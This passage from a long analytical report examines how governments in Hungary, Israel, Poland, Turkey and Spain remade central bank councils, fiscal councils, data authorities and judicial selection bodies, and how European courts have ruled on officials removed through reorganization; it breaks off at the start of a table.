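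The European Central Bank (ECB) objected to the new selection rule. Goldman Sachs analysts, quoted by Diplomacy & Trade, predicted that a threat of EU legal action wouldn't stop the appointments and that even a ruling against Hungary probably wouldn't force the new members out. Parliament filled the seats in March 2011. *Hungary govt seeks to reassure mkts with cbank nominees* (Szakacs and Peto, 2011) reported that the last two appointees promised to fight inflation, which eased fears of hasty rate cuts. But the outsiders held four of the seven seats, and from August 2012 they repeatedly outvoted Simor and his deputies to cut rates.

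By then the alliance had also passed the December 2011 central bank act, which allowed two more council members, one of them a third deputy governor, and moved many of the governor's powers to the council and a revived executive board. The Budapest lawyer Gárdos (2012) notes that parliament had amended the previous act ten times in two years. A separate constitutional provision let parliament merge the bank with the financial supervisor under a new president, which would have made Simor a vice president.

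The ECB (2011) argued that putting someone above the governor would breach the limits on dismissal, and that the government could use the extra seats to influence decisions. The MNB said it had managed well with two deputies. It also pointed out that a 2007 law had set the council's size at five to seven members because international research suggested this was best for a country like Hungary. It proposed staggering the members' terms, which would have prevented a repeat of March 2011.

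This time the International Monetary Fund and the EU had financial leverage, because Hungary wanted a loan of about €15 billion from them. Both demanded changes before they would negotiate, and the Commission also began legal proceedings in January 2012. Hungary gave up the merger and agreed that no government representative would attend the council's meetings, according to XpatLoop's *Ministry Submits Amendments To Hungary's Central Bank Law* (2012). Hungary also tied the rules on dismissing council members to the EU's own. EUbusiness' *EU closes Hungary central bank infringement case* (2012) reports that the Commission closed the case on July 19.

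The amended law kept the enlargement: it still allowed up to three deputy governors, and parliament still chose the outside members (MNB, 2012). When Simor's term ended in March 2013, Prime Minister Orbán replaced him with György Matolcsy, the economy minister who had announced the new selection rule in 2010. A third deputy governor and a fifth outside member joined the same month, bringing the council to nine, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Matolcsy takes central bank governor oath*. The alliance had now chosen seven of the nine members.

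The government also revived the merger, and on October 1, 2013, the bank absorbed the financial supervisor, with Matolcsy in charge of both. Budapest Business Journal's *Parliament approves PSzÁF-MNB integration* reports that the ECB welcomed the idea, because a country with a small financial market has good reason to put supervision in one place. It objected mainly to the rushed timetable. This was consistent with its earlier position, since the new version put nobody above the governor. But the government had planned to put the merged body under a new president when a critic ran the bank, and put it under the governor once an ally held that post, so control was probably at least part of its purpose.

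### The Fiscal Council

Hungary set up its Fiscal Council in 2008, during the financial crisis, to publish independent forecasts and estimate what proposed laws would cost. The president, the central bank governor and the head of the State Audit Office each nominated one member. Anyone who had held political office or been active in a party in the previous four years was ineligible. Fidesz opposed the law that created the council, but in early 2009 parliament elected all three members unanimously.

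That agreement protected them for less than two years. In late 2010 the council called the government's medium-term forecasts much too optimistic, and a Fidesz member of parliament proposed cutting nearly all the council's funding. The government then disbanded the staff and replaced the members with a part-time, unpaid chair and two officials who sat on the council because of their other jobs. George Kopits (2011) reports in *Independent Fiscal Institutions* that the official reason was to save money.

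Kopits chaired the original council, so he is not neutral, but he makes a good argument that the saving was a false economy. Investors charged Hungary extra interest because they doubted its budgets, and he estimated that lowering this premium to the average of neighboring countries would save well over €1 billion a year. A small team of economists would have paid for itself many times over if it had achieved even a small part of that. The need for savings also can't explain why the elected members were removed, since the government could have cut their pay and staff but kept them in office.

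By late 2010 the alliance had put its own people in the presidency and the State Audit Office, two of the offices that nominated members of the old council. That couldn't have given it quick control, because the sitting members' terms ran until 2018. The new design made the office-holders themselves members. The other two could outvote Simor until Matolcsy took his seat in 2013.

The new constitution then gave this weaker council a veto that its predecessor had never had. From 2012 until 2026, parliament needed the council's consent to pass a budget. If there was no budget by the end of March, the country's president could dissolve parliament and call an election. The veto might have been a useful, if drastic, limit on debt if independent experts had held it, but after March 2013 the alliance had chosen all three members. They had little reason to obstruct the alliance's budgets, but any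 two of them could block the budget of a future government of another party and put that government at risk of an early election.

### The data-protection commissioner

Before 2012 Hungary had four parliamentary ombudsmen, officials who investigate complaints against the state. One handled data protection and access to public information. András Jóri held that job and was due to serve until September 2014, but parliament abolished the post from January 1, 2012, and created the National Authority for Data Protection and Freedom of Information.

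There was a good reason to replace the commissioner with a new authority, which could fine offenders as the commissioner couldn't. The Venice Commission questioned the arguments for abolishing the old post but found that the new law met European standards as a whole. The law's weak point was that parliament no longer had any part in choosing the authority's head. Lundgren and Fischerová note that the prime minister and the president, who now made the choice, would usually come from the same party.

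The reform did not require Jóri's removal either, since Parliament could have let him run the new authority until 2014. The civil-rights ombudsman, Máté Szabó, made a similar move. The reform merged the remaining ombudsmen's work under a new commissioner for fundamental rights, and Szabó took that job and kept his original end date.

The European Commission said in April 2012 that reorganizing an authority was no reason to cut short its head's term. By then Hungary had amended the law to strengthen the data-protection authority's independence, setting clear grounds for dismissing its head and allowing a dismissal to be challenged in court. But it didn't reinstate Jóri, and the EU's top court ruled against Hungary in 2014.

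### How the new appointees were protected

In each of these cases, a reorganization gave the government a reason to make new appointments. Some of the reorganizations had good reasons behind them, but those reasons justified new powers or a new structure much more often than new people. The alliance also cut members' terms short without a reorganization. In 2010 it changed the law so that parliament had to choose the National Election Committee again before local elections, which ended five members' four-year terms after about five months.

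Long terms then protected the new appointees from the next government. Where the alliance used two-thirds rules, these protected them too, because a government with an ordinary majority couldn't rewrite the cardinal laws behind the appointments. The alliance lengthened the chief prosecutor's term from six years to nine and raised the vote needed to elect a successor from a simple majority to two-thirds. The incumbent would also stay in office if parliament failed to elect a successor when the term ended in 2019, under the same kind of rule that applied to constitutional judges.

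These protections went largely untested at first because the alliance won the elections of 2014, 2018 and 2022. It was still in power when the first Media Council's terms ended in 2019, and it chose the replacements too. The later appointments mattered more because their terms were due to run past the election of April 2026. The Media Council members chosen in 2019 were due to serve until 2028. In March 2023 parliament elected two members of the Monetary Council by 126 votes to 60, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Lawmakers Pick Central Bank Policymakers*. Their six-year terms were due to end in 2029. In 2025 Mihály Varga succeeded Matolcsy as central bank governor, as he had as economy minister in 2013, for a term ending in 2031.

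European institutions had most success where EU law already protected an office, as it did at the central bank and the data authority. Kopits thinks EU minimum standards for fiscal councils might have saved his, but none existed. Even where EU law applied, it mainly restricted dismissals and gave the Commission little say over who chose the members or how many there were. Stronger protections against dismissal also covered later officeholders. Those that Hungary accepted in July 2012, while Simor was governor of the central bank, protected his successor, Matolcsy, eight months later.

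## What happens when politicians remake the body that selects judges?

Hungary's governing alliance gained more from controlling who nominated constitutional court judges than from adding four seats to the court. In many countries, a committee or council, called a selection body, chooses or nominates judges. A government that controls this body can shape every later appointment without enlarging any court.

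Remaking the body that selects judges is slower than adding seats, because the new selectors have to wait for vacancies. Suppose a court has fifteen judges, five of whom are allies of the government, and one seat opens each year. The government could add six seats and have a majority within weeks. New selectors would have to replace three opponents, which would take at least three years, and longer if some of the retiring judges are allies.

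Adding seats changes one court once, but a selection body usually fills the lower courts too and decides who gets promoted. Israel's selection body appointed 168 judges below the Supreme Court in about two years, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel’s Renewed Judicial Overhaul*. Promotion also gives selectors some influence over judges they didn't choose. A trial judge who hopes for a seat on a higher court has reason to think about the new selectors as soon as they take over, and perhaps before.

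### How Israel chose its judges

Israel's Judicial Selection Committee appoints every judge in the country. Under the long-standing rules, it had nine members: three Supreme Court justices, two representatives of the Israel Bar Association, two ministers and two members of the Knesset, Israel's single-chamber parliament. The justice minister chairs it. By tradition one of the Knesset members came from the opposition, so the coalition controlled three of the nine votes.

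Five votes were enough to appoint a lower-court judge, so the justices and the Bar's representatives could do it without any politician's vote. Supreme Court appointments worked the same way until 2008, when Gideon Sa'ar, then an opposition legislator, got the Knesset to raise the requirement for them to seven votes. Any three members could then block a Supreme Court candidate, so the coalition and the justices each had a veto. The Bar's two representatives could also block a candidate if the opposition's member joined them.

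On January 4, 2023, a week after Benjamin Netanyahu's new government took office, Israeli Justice Minister Yariv Levin announced a plan to limit the courts' power. Part of it would give the governing coalition control over appointments to every court. The bill passed the first of its three readings in March, amid huge weekly protests. On March 26 Netanyahu fired his defense minister, Yoav Gallant, for urging a pause. The next day, with the country's largest union on strike, Netanyahu paused the plan.

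The government did pass another part of the plan that July, a law that stopped judges from striking down government decisions as unreasonable. The Supreme Court annulled the law in January 2024, the first time it had struck down part of a Basic Law (Stein 2026, Center for Israel Education). Israel's Basic Laws serve as its constitution, although the Knesset can amend most of them by a simple majority.

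Levin tried again to change the selection committee in January 2025, with a milder proposal he wrote with Sa'ar, who was by then foreign minister. The Knesset passed it in March by 67 votes to 1. The margin was that wide because the opposition boycotted the vote.

### Counting the votes

The amendment kept the committee at nine members but replaced the Bar's representatives with two lawyers qualified to serve on the Supreme Court. The coalition's Knesset members would choose one and the opposition's would choose the other. A Supreme Court appointment would need five votes instead of seven, including at least one from each political side, but would not require a justice's vote. A lower-court appointment would still need five votes, but would now have to include votes from at least one coalition member, one opposition member and one justice. The changes were to take effect when the next Knesset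 began its term.

The table shows how many extra votes each group needs to fill a Supreme Court seat if its own members vote together.

| Group | Members, old rules | Members, new rules | Extra votes needed, old rules | Extra votes needed, new rules | Can it block a candidate alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | 3 | 4 | 4, including a justice | 1, from the opposition | Yes, under both |
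| Opposition | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3, including one from the coalition | Only under the new rules |
| Justices | 3 | 3 | 4, including one from the coalition | 2, one from each political side | Only under the old rules |
| Bar Association | 2 | 0 | 5 | No members | No |

The coalition gained the most, because it used to need four outside votes and now needs only one, which either of the opposition's two members can supply. The opposition also gained, because it had no veto before. But it can block a candidate only if both of its members vote against, and an opposition usually consists of several parties, one of which the coalition might win over with a favor on another matter. A candidate can now be approved by six votes to three even if all three justices vote against.

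The coalition, the opposition and the justices each gained a veto over lower-court appointments. The Israel Democracy Institute, which opposed the change, warns that a judge whose rulings anger either political side might never get promoted. The vetoes could also leave many seats empty. The Knesset acknowledged that risk but said it had to be accepted to get broader agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post.

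The amendment lets the committee break a deadlock over Supreme Court appointments once in each Knesset term, if two seats have been empty for a long time. The coalition's members and the opposition's members each submit a list of candidates, and the rest of the committee chooses from each list. If they choose no one from a list, the side that submitted it can eventually make the choice. At a hearing in June 2026, Justice Yael Willner asked whether this would encourage both sides to avoid compromise and wait, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset defends judicial appointments law in High Court filing*.

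A fallback that lets each side choose its own judge if it waits long enough would probably discourage compromise, because neither side has much reason to accept a moderate sooner. Giving the choice to someone outside both camps would encourage compromise, since each side would risk getting a judge it liked less than the compromise candidate.

### A committee that didn't meet

With three votes, Levin couldn't get his candidates appointed under the old rules, but as chair he decided when the committee met. He first used this power to delay choosing a new Supreme Court president, which takes only a simple majority. The committee had always chosen the longest-serving justice. Levin preferred Yosef Elron, a conservative with less seniority, but didn't have the votes. After the previous president retired in October 2023, he kept the question off the agenda. The Supreme Court ruled in September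 2024 that he had to start the process. In Ynet's *Justice minister must convene committee to select head of High Court*, Levin called the order a slap in the face for the coalition's roughly 2.5 million voters. He stalled until January 2025, when the committee elected Isaac Amit five to none. Levin and the coalition's other two members stayed away.

Levin then refused to sign Amit's appointment order or publish it in the official gazette, and argued in court that Amit wasn't the lawful president without those steps. In June 2026 three justices called his arguments "spurious", as Sharon reports in *In scathing rebuke, High Court rules Levin must cooperate with Court President*. They pointed out that Levin had signed the order for the deputy president, whom the committee had elected at the same meeting. They also held that his signature was a formality, because otherwise the minister could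 veto anyone the committee chose.

After electing Amit, the committee didn't meet again for almost a year and a half. Levin said there was no broad agreement on candidates. By the spring of 2026, the district court in Beersheba was five judges short and the one in Haifa was short by three. The Movement for Quality Government, a civic group, had petitioned the Supreme Court in July 2025. On May 31, 2026, three justices ruled unanimously that Levin had to convene the committee to choose district judges, starting with Beersheba and Haifa.

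The ruling didn't cover the four empty seats on the Supreme Court. The justices cited the special rules for appointments there, presumably because a meeting would achieve little unless seven members could agree. They did urge Levin and the other members to try harder, according to The Jerusalem Post. Levin called the decision "patently illegal", but the committee met on June 28 and chose 68 people for posts across the court system. The Jerusalem Post's *Judicial Selection Committee selects 68 for court system after year-and-a-half freeze* (2026) reports that district courts were still short of judges. Levin may not have given up much, since a legal commentator quoted in Haredim 10's *Levin succeeded* (2026) said he had been willing from the start to accept the names published for the district courts.

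Levin had insisted on two Supreme Court candidates who had helped design the 2023 plan, and the six members outside the coalition rejected both. The seats stayed empty, and because the first three justices to retire without a replacement were all liberals, the court moved to the right without any appointments. Kosař and Šipulová would call this emptying, although here the six members' refusal to accept Levin's candidates contributed to it.

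Delay also left the vacancies to be filled under the new rules. The committee can't vote on candidates until 45 days after their names appear in the official gazette, and ordinary appointments generally stop once an election period begins, according to JBizNews' *High Court to hear petition against Levin over Judicial Selection Committee freeze*. A chair who waits long enough therefore leaves the seats for the next Knesset. Justice Dafna Barak-Erez pointed to this incentive when the new law was a few months away, asking, "why appoint Supreme Court justices now?" The new committee would have started with four of the court's fifteen seats to fill.

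Better procedural rules could have prevented most of this. If any four members could call a meeting, or if the committee had to meet within a fixed time after a seat fell vacant, the chair could still vote but couldn't stop the other members from voting. The court's order had a similar effect for the district courts, but it came ten months after the petition and depended on a minister obeying a ruling he considered illegal.

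### Should judges help choose judges?

All eleven sitting justices heard the challenge to the 2025 amendment on June 21, 2026. The petitioners and Attorney General Gali Baharav-Miara argued that the amendment damages judicial independence so badly that the Knesset can't enact it even as part of a Basic Law. The Knesset replied that the court may not annul constitutional rules just because it prefers the old ones. Bandel (2026) reported in *Israel’s constitutional crisis deepens as 10 explosive petitions await High Court rulings* that most of the justices signaled they were considering intervention.

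The justices had a stake in the case because the amendment takes away their veto over who joins them, but no other Israeli court could hear it. India's Supreme Court was in the same position in 2015, when it struck down a commission that would have ended senior judges' control over appointments.

The reformers have a good point about that veto. Israel's Supreme Court has claimed the power to strike down laws since 1995, and judges who can block candidates may keep out people who would use that power differently. In the United States and Germany, politicians choose the judges who review legislation. The Knesset argued that the justices' role in picking their colleagues had harmed public trust, and that giving elected representatives more say would produce a more diverse court. It said lawmakers could reasonably accept somewhat lower professional standards in return, but denied that standards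 would fall.

The complaint about the Bar is also reasonable. Its representatives voted on promoting judges they and their colleagues appeared before, and investigators once suspected a representative of advancing appointments in return for a bribe. The justices questioned whether replacing these lawyers with other lawyers would help. It would help a little, because practicing lawyers would no longer elect the people who vote on judges' careers. The Bar also argued that it knows more than anyone about how judges behave in court, but it could share that knowledge without a vote.

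None of this explains why a Supreme Court appointment shouldn't need the support of at least one justice. The amendment requires at least one justice to agree to the appointment of a magistrate, so its sponsors evidently thought judges' views were useful. They could have required the same for the Supreme Court, which would have ended the justices' collective veto without letting politicians make appointments alone.

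Critics also fear that judges will carry a party label. Amit said at the hearing that two justices could arrive within a year with "chosen by the coalition" and "chosen by the opposition" written on their foreheads, and that within fifteen years politicians alone would have chosen the whole court (The Jerusalem Post, *High Court raises concerns over biased judges after committee overhaul*). The Knesset answered that people can already find out who supported a judge, and that judges must decide independently of their supporters. It is hard to say in advance whether the labels would reduce trust more than the old system did.

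The effect on lower-court judges looks like the more serious problem. Supreme Court justices serve until 70 and need little more from the committee, but a district judge who wants to join the Supreme Court depends on it for promotion. One of the justices wondered whether such a judge would need to "find favor in the eyes of politicians" and write rulings they liked. Under the old rules, ambitious judges had to please the justices instead, which may have encouraged conformity, but the government is a party to more cases than the justices were.

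The delayed start counts in the reformers' favor. Polls predicted that the coalition would lose the next election, so its opponents might be the first to use the new rules. A government trying to pack the body would normally insist on making the new appointments itself. The four empty seats weaken this defense only partly, because the coalition couldn't be sure of filling them.

### The repeal bill

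The coalition lost the election of October 27, 2026. The parties opposed to Netanyahu won 67 of the 120 seats, including 19 for Arab parties, and his bloc won 53, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Knesset advances bills repealing Netanyahu’s judicial overhaul laws*. Most of the parties refused to govern with the Arab parties, so nobody had yet formed a government, and Netanyahu stayed on as caretaker. But his opponents could pass laws together, and they quickly introduced a bill to bring back the old committee.

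The bill passed its first reading on November 30 by 60 votes to 43, according to Israel National News' *Knesset passes bill reversing changes to Judicial Selection Committee in first reading* (2026). The 60 to 4 count in The Jerusalem Post's *Bill to repeal Judicial Selection Committee changes passes first reading* looks like a misprint. On December 7 a special committee approved the bill for its last two readings, and the Knesset was due to hold the final vote later that day, according to Israel National News' *Bill to repeal change Judicial Selection Committee composition approved in committee* (2026). The Supreme Court doesn't appear to have ruled on the amendment, and it would have little left to decide if the amendment were repealed.

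Efrat Rayten, one of the bill's sponsors, said it was "not intended to destroy, but to repair". The bill would also help her side if they manage to form a government. Under the old rules, the new coalition would have three votes, and the justices and the Bar's representatives would have five. Together they would have eight, one more than they need to fill all four empty seats without any vote from Netanyahu's camp. Under the amendment, the new coalition would need at least one vote from the opposition. The old rules don't protect the opposition when the coalition and the justices agree, though they do protect those two groups from each other.

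The Knesset could repeal the change and restore the old committee without a special majority, but a later coalition could remake it just as easily.

### Poland and Turkey

Governments in Poland and Turkey remade their judicial councils without waiting for an election, and politicians came to choose a much larger share of the members than in Israel. The table's figures include ministers, legislators and anyone whom politicians select freely.

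| Change | Members politicians chose before | Members politicians chose after | When the new body took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2025 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 | Not before the next election |
| Poland, 2017 | 8 of 25 | 23 of 25 | Within three months |
| Turkey, 2010 | 2 of 7 | 6 of 22 | Within two months |
| Turkey, 2017 | 6 of 22 | 13 of 13 | Within two months |

Poland's National Council of the Judiciary nominates judges, and the country's president appoints them. Fifteen of the council's 25 members are judges. Other judges used to elect them, but the constitution doesn't specify who should. In December 2017 the governing party, Law and Justice, used this omission to pass a law that let the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, choose them instead. The law also ended the sitting judge-members' four-year terms early, so one of them, Jan Grzęda, took Poland to the European Court of Human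 Rights.

Poland's government said that elected politicians should have more say over the courts, and pointed out that Spain's parliament also elects the judges on its council. But Spain requires three-fifths of each house, so the main parties have to agree. When they once failed to, the council stayed in office more than five years past its term. Poland's law also required three-fifths, but if a vote fell short, an absolute majority was enough in the next one. A governing party with a majority could therefore win alone by waiting for the second vote.

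The new council started work in spring 2018. Over the next six years it nominated more than 2,000 judges, whose status is still in dispute. Its nominees filled two new chambers of the Supreme Court, one of which disciplined other judges, and in 2020 one of them became the court's president. Parliament had created new seats on the court, so the council could nominate judges to it without waiting for ordinary retirements.

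Turkey's council has even more power, since it also transfers, disciplines and dismisses judges. Before 2010 it had seven members: the justice minister, the ministry's top official, and five senior judges whom the president picked from lists drawn up by the two highest courts. A constitutional referendum in September 2010 enlarged it to 22 members and let judges and prosecutors across the country elect ten of them. European advisers welcomed much of the reform because the old council represented only the top of the profession.

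The October 2010 elections didn't produce an independent council, because candidates widely believed to have the Justice Ministry's support won all ten seats. Early the next year parliament enlarged the two highest courts, and within six months of the elections the council had packed them, appointing 160 new judges to one and 51 to the other.

Many of the appointees were reportedly close to the movement of the preacher Fethullah Gülen. The movement had been allied with the government but broke with it in 2013, when prosecutors opened corruption investigations into ministers' families. In 2014 parliament gave the justice minister more control over the council, and candidates friendly to the government won most of its elected seats. After the failed coup of July 2016, which the government blamed on Gülen's followers, the council dismissed roughly 4,000 judges and prosecutors.

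A second referendum, in April 2017, cut the council to 13 members and ended the elections. The president now appoints four members directly and also appoints the justice minister and a deputy, who both sit on the council. Parliament elects the other seven. The new council has since assigned thousands of newly recruited judges to the courts, many of them to posts the purge had emptied.

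## When does European law forbid ending a term of office through reorganization?

In seven main cases since 2012, European courts have ruled against Hungary, Poland or Spain for using a change in the law to cut short someone's time in office. In one of them, Jan Grzęda won in 2022, four years after losing his seat on Poland's judicial council. He received €30,000 but didn't get the seat back. Together, the rulings give a workable test for when a reorganization may end a term. The test is stricter than the ones some American courts applied to abolished offices, because the person who lost the job doesn't have to prove bad faith.

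### What the two courts can order

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, applies EU law. The European Commission can sue a government there, and if the Court finds a breach, the government must take the measures needed to comply. The Court doesn't specify those measures, but the Commission can sue again and ask for fines if the government does too little. The Court can also order a government to suspend a law while a case is pending. National courts can ask the Court what EU law means and then decide the case themselves, which helps a dismissed official because a national court can often annul the dismissal.

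The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, belongs to the Council of Europe, an organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Individuals can sue a state there once they have tried its own courts, and a committee of the member governments checks that the state complies with the judgment. The court usually awards money, but it can also order reinstatement. In 2013 it ordered Ukraine to reinstate Oleksandr Volkov, a Supreme Court judge whom parliament had dismissed. Halmai (2017), in *The Early Retirement Age of the Hungarian Judges*, therefore overstates the limits on the court's powers by writing that it couldn't put a dismissed court president back in office.

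The Venice Commission's opinions aren't binding, but both courts cite them.

### Hungary's retired judges

In January 2012 Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. This forced out about 274 judges, according to Halmai, including four of the five appeals court presidents and 20 of the 74 Supreme Court judges. Those who had already turned 62 had to leave by June 30.

Hungary's Constitutional Court annulled the change in July 2012, holding that such a sudden cut violated judicial independence. Two dissenters chosen by the governing alliance argued that independence protects a judge's decisions in a particular case but not the judge's job. The ruling came too late to keep the judges in office, and the majority accepted that it didn't automatically reinstate them. Prime Minister Orbán said the next day that the new system would stay.

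The Commission had meanwhile sued Hungary under a directive against discrimination at work. In *European Commission v Hungary* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that Hungary could legitimately want a uniform retirement age and more openings for young lawyers, but it found the change too abrupt. Judges had good reason to expect to work until 70, the law gave them a year at most, and their pensions would be at least 30% lower than their pay. By contrast, Hungary was raising the general pension age from 62 to 65 over eight years, with four years' notice. Replacing eight age groups of judges at once would also leave few openings for young lawyers in the years that followed.

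Hungary responded with a law that lowered judges' retirement age to 65 over ten years, and the Commission closed the case in November 2013, according to Agence Europe's *Procedure against Hungarian decision on judges officially closed* (2013). The judges could return to ordinary judging with back pay or take a year's salary. Court presidents and heads of division could get their old posts back only if nobody had filled them. A group of retired judges told the Strasbourg court that only two such posts were still vacant nationwide, according to a case summary on Lexploria.

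The alliance therefore kept much of what it had gained. Parliament had frozen judicial appointments from June 2011 until January 2012, which left the choice of new court leaders to the new administration. The EU ruling didn't undo those choices, because a case about age discrimination could get older people their jobs back but couldn't settle who should run the courts.

### The data-protection commissioner

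The second case against Hungary concerned the independence of its data-protection supervisor. Hungary had replaced its commissioner, András Jóri, with a new authority under someone else. EU law required such supervisors to act with "complete independence". Hungary argued that this meant freedom from instructions, which the new authority had. It also argued that a state free to choose the type of institution must be free to choose who runs it. The two dissenting judges had made a similar argument about courts.

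In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument. Officials who know that the government can end their terms may start doing what it wants without being told, which the Court called "prior compliance". Independence therefore includes the right to serve a full term, unless a ground for removal already in the law applies. Hungary could change the model, but both bodies had essentially the same tasks, and the authority had taken over the commissioner's files. Hungary had written the end of Jóri's term into its constitutional provisions, but a state can't use its own constitution as a defense against EU law.

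Hungary's best argument was that reinstating Jóri would mean removing the new head, Attila Péterfalvi, before the end of his nine-year term, which would repeat the breach. The Court replied only that this was a question about how to comply with the ruling. Still, the difficulty was real, and it grows the longer a case lasts. The ruling came less than six months before Jóri's term would have ended anyway. Hungary apologized to Jóri and paid him compensation, and Péterfalvi stayed in office.

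### The president of Hungary's Supreme Court

András Baka became president of the Supreme Court in 2009 for a six-year term. He also headed the National Council of Justice, a role in which the law required him to comment on bills that affected the courts. He criticized several of the alliance's bills, including the one that lowered the retirement age. *Baka v. Hungary* (2012), a European Court of Human Rights statement of facts based on his account, describes what followed. On November 23, 2011, a governing-party legislator proposed an amendment ending his term, and parliament passed it five days later. The Supreme Court became the Kúria (its historical name), and Baka lost the presidency three and a half years early. The other judges moved to the Kúria, and he stayed on as an ordinary judge.

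Parliament also required the Kúria's president to have served five years as a judge, and Baka's 17 years on the Strasbourg court didn't count.

Hungary argued that the job had changed because a new office now administered the courts. The Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, ruled for Baka in June 2016 by fifteen votes to two. It found two violations of the European Convention on Human Rights. First, no court could review his removal, because parliament had carried it out by legislation, some of it constitutional. Second, the sequence of events suggested that he had lost the post for his public criticism, and Hungary failed to show otherwise. The court awarded him €70,000 plus costs.

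He had a free-speech claim because he had spoken out. An official who lost his post in the same reorganization but had kept quiet would have had only the claim about access to a court.

### A merger with good reasons

Spain's case is the most useful for oversight boards because the reform was a real merger. In 2013 Spain combined its telecoms regulator with seven other bodies, including those for competition, energy and the post. The government wanted to save money and regulate network industries consistently. The telecoms regulator's president, Bernardo Lorenzo, and a board member, Xabier Ormaetxea, had begun six-year terms in May 2011. The government ended both terms in October 2013, although none of the six legal grounds for removal applied. EU Law Radar's *Case C-424/15, Ormaetxea Garai* notes that the dismissals took effect before they were published.

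According to Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich (2017), in *Towards a higher degree of independence of competition authorities*, other regulators also lost their posts, but only these two sued. Spain's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. In its *Sentencia de 19 de octubre de 2016* (2016), the Court held that EU telecoms law allowed the merger even while members' terms were still running. But the law didn't allow Spain to dismiss members early merely because of the merger, without rules to ensure that this wouldn't harm their independence. Spain had included transitional rules in a 2011 reform but left them out in 2013.

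Yves Bot, the advocate general who advised the Court, described rules that would have been enough. Under those rules, the presidents could have served out their terms, and the government could have waited to appoint new members until fewer than six of the old ones had time left. The Court didn't say whether weaker rules would be enough. It had told Hungary to let the supervisor finish his term, but it told Spain only to protect independence, so a government may still be able to end terms early if it compensates the members. Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich doubt that money alone would cure the breach. They seem right, because a government could still remove a critic by giving them full pay.

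Spain's Supreme Court annulled the two regulators' dismissals and ordered their reinstatement with back pay and interest (*Sentencia de 19 de enero de 2017*, in Spain's official gazette, BOE, 2017). Both men joined the merged regulator, the CNMC, that September, according to its own announcement (CNMC, 2017). Lorenzo stayed until January 2025 (*Real Decreto 60/2025, de 28 de enero*, BOE, 2025), about twice as long as the time he had lost.

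### Poland's judges

In April 2018 Poland lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, including for those already on the court. This affected nearly a third of the judges, including the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose six-year term under the constitution ran until 2020. Poland's president could let individual judges stay, without having to give reasons.

The Commission relied this time on Article 19 of the EU treaty, which obliges states to provide effective legal protection and therefore independent courts. In *Commission v. Poland* (C-619/18), decided in June 2019, the Court of Justice held that states can remove judges early only for a legitimate reason, by proportionate means, and without raising reasonable doubt that the courts are free from outside influence. Poland said it was aligning judges with the general retirement age. The Court had accepted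 that Hungary genuinely had a similar aim, but it doubted that Poland did because of the Polish president's discretion and the number of judges affected.

Those judges were already back at work. In October 2018, less than three weeks after the Commission sued, the Court ordered Poland to suspend the law, and the Polish parliament restored the judges the next month.

*Grzęda v. Poland* concerned the law that ended the terms of the judicial council's judge-members. The Strasbourg court held by sixteen votes to one that the constitution's four-year term gave Grzęda at least an arguable right to finish it, and that Poland had wrongly left him without a court to hear his complaint. It didn't decide whether parliament could choose the council's members. A few months later the court also found for Waldemar Żurek, the council's former spokesman. Because Żurek had publicly criticized the government,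 the court found that Poland had violated his right to free speech too, as it had found for Baka.

In *Pająk and Others v. Poland* (2023), four female judges challenged a law that lowered the retirement age for judges from 67 to 60 for women and 65 for men. They needed official permission to continue working and could not appeal to a court when they did not get it. The European Court of Human Rights found that Poland had denied them access to a court and discriminated against them as women. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026) cites the case for the broader point that losing an office early affects a person's income, pension and professional reputation.

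### Five questions

No court has put the whole test into one judgment, but the rulings turn on five questions.

1. Was the term guaranteed? The law in force when the person took office must have set a term or retirement age and limited the grounds for removal. An official who serves at the government's pleasure has little to protect.
2. Did the institution's function continue? A new name or structure doesn't matter if the new body does essentially the same work.
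3. Was there an objective reason beyond the reorganization itself? The reason has to explain why this person must leave. Spain's savings explained the merger but not the dismissals.
4. Were there transitional rules or a right to serve out the term? Their absence counted against Hungary in both EU cases and against Spain.
5. Could the person go to court? If not, that can be a violation in Strasbourg even if the reform was otherwise sound.

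If the merger of two five-member commissions instead created a board of five, the government could pass the test by seating all ten members at first and making no new appointments until fewer than five remained. A member who objected could sue. If the government ended all ten terms and picked five new members, it would probably lose in court, however much the merger saved.

A sham reorganization is easier to judge. Suppose a government abolishes a data-protection office on a Friday and opens a "privacy agency" on Monday, with the same files and a new head. The weekend gap might have satisfied some American courts, but it doesn't help the government in Europe, where the test is whether the work continued. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee adds that a reorganization meant only to remove someone is in bad faith even if every formal step was lawful, though under the EU rulings the ousted official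 wouldn't need to prove bad faith.

The answer is less clear when part of the work ends. If a government stopped licensing an activity, the head of the licensing office would have a weaker claim to stay, since there would be nothing left to supervise.

### Where the protection stops

The EU rules cover only offices that EU law requires to be independent. Besides courts and data-protection authorities, these include central banks and several kinds of regulator. *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* gives the heads of telecoms regulators terms of at least three years. EU energy law, quoted on Lexploria, requires terms of five to seven years and limits the grounds for ending them early. The EU added protection for competition authorities only in 2019, so members of the one Spain abolished in the 2013 merger would have had a weaker case than Lorenzo and Ormaetxea.

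Spuller (2026), in *Hungary's Constitutional Boomerang*, doubts that the age-discrimination directive covers constitutional judges, who serve fixed terms. He suggests that they might instead invoke the rule of law as a basic value of the EU, following an April 2026 ruling on Hungary's child-protection law. That argument could extend protection to many more bodies, but the ruling did not concern terms of office.

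The test also offers little protection against packing. When a government adds seats, nobody's term ends, so no official has grounds for a complaint. *Commission v. Poland* addressed the judges Poland forced out of its Supreme Court, but not the seats it had added. Changing who selects officials is just as hard to challenge if the government waits for terms to end. In Jóri's case, the Court didn't object to letting the prime minister nominate Jóri's successor.

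European courts sometimes examine how members got their seats. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal wasn't an independent court, partly because of irregularities in the appointment of three judges. Parliament had elected them to seats that the previous parliament had already lawfully filled. A government that creates new seats by a valid law and fills them by the prescribed procedure avoids that defect.

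The remedies are the other weakness.

| Office-holders | Left office | Decisive ruling | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
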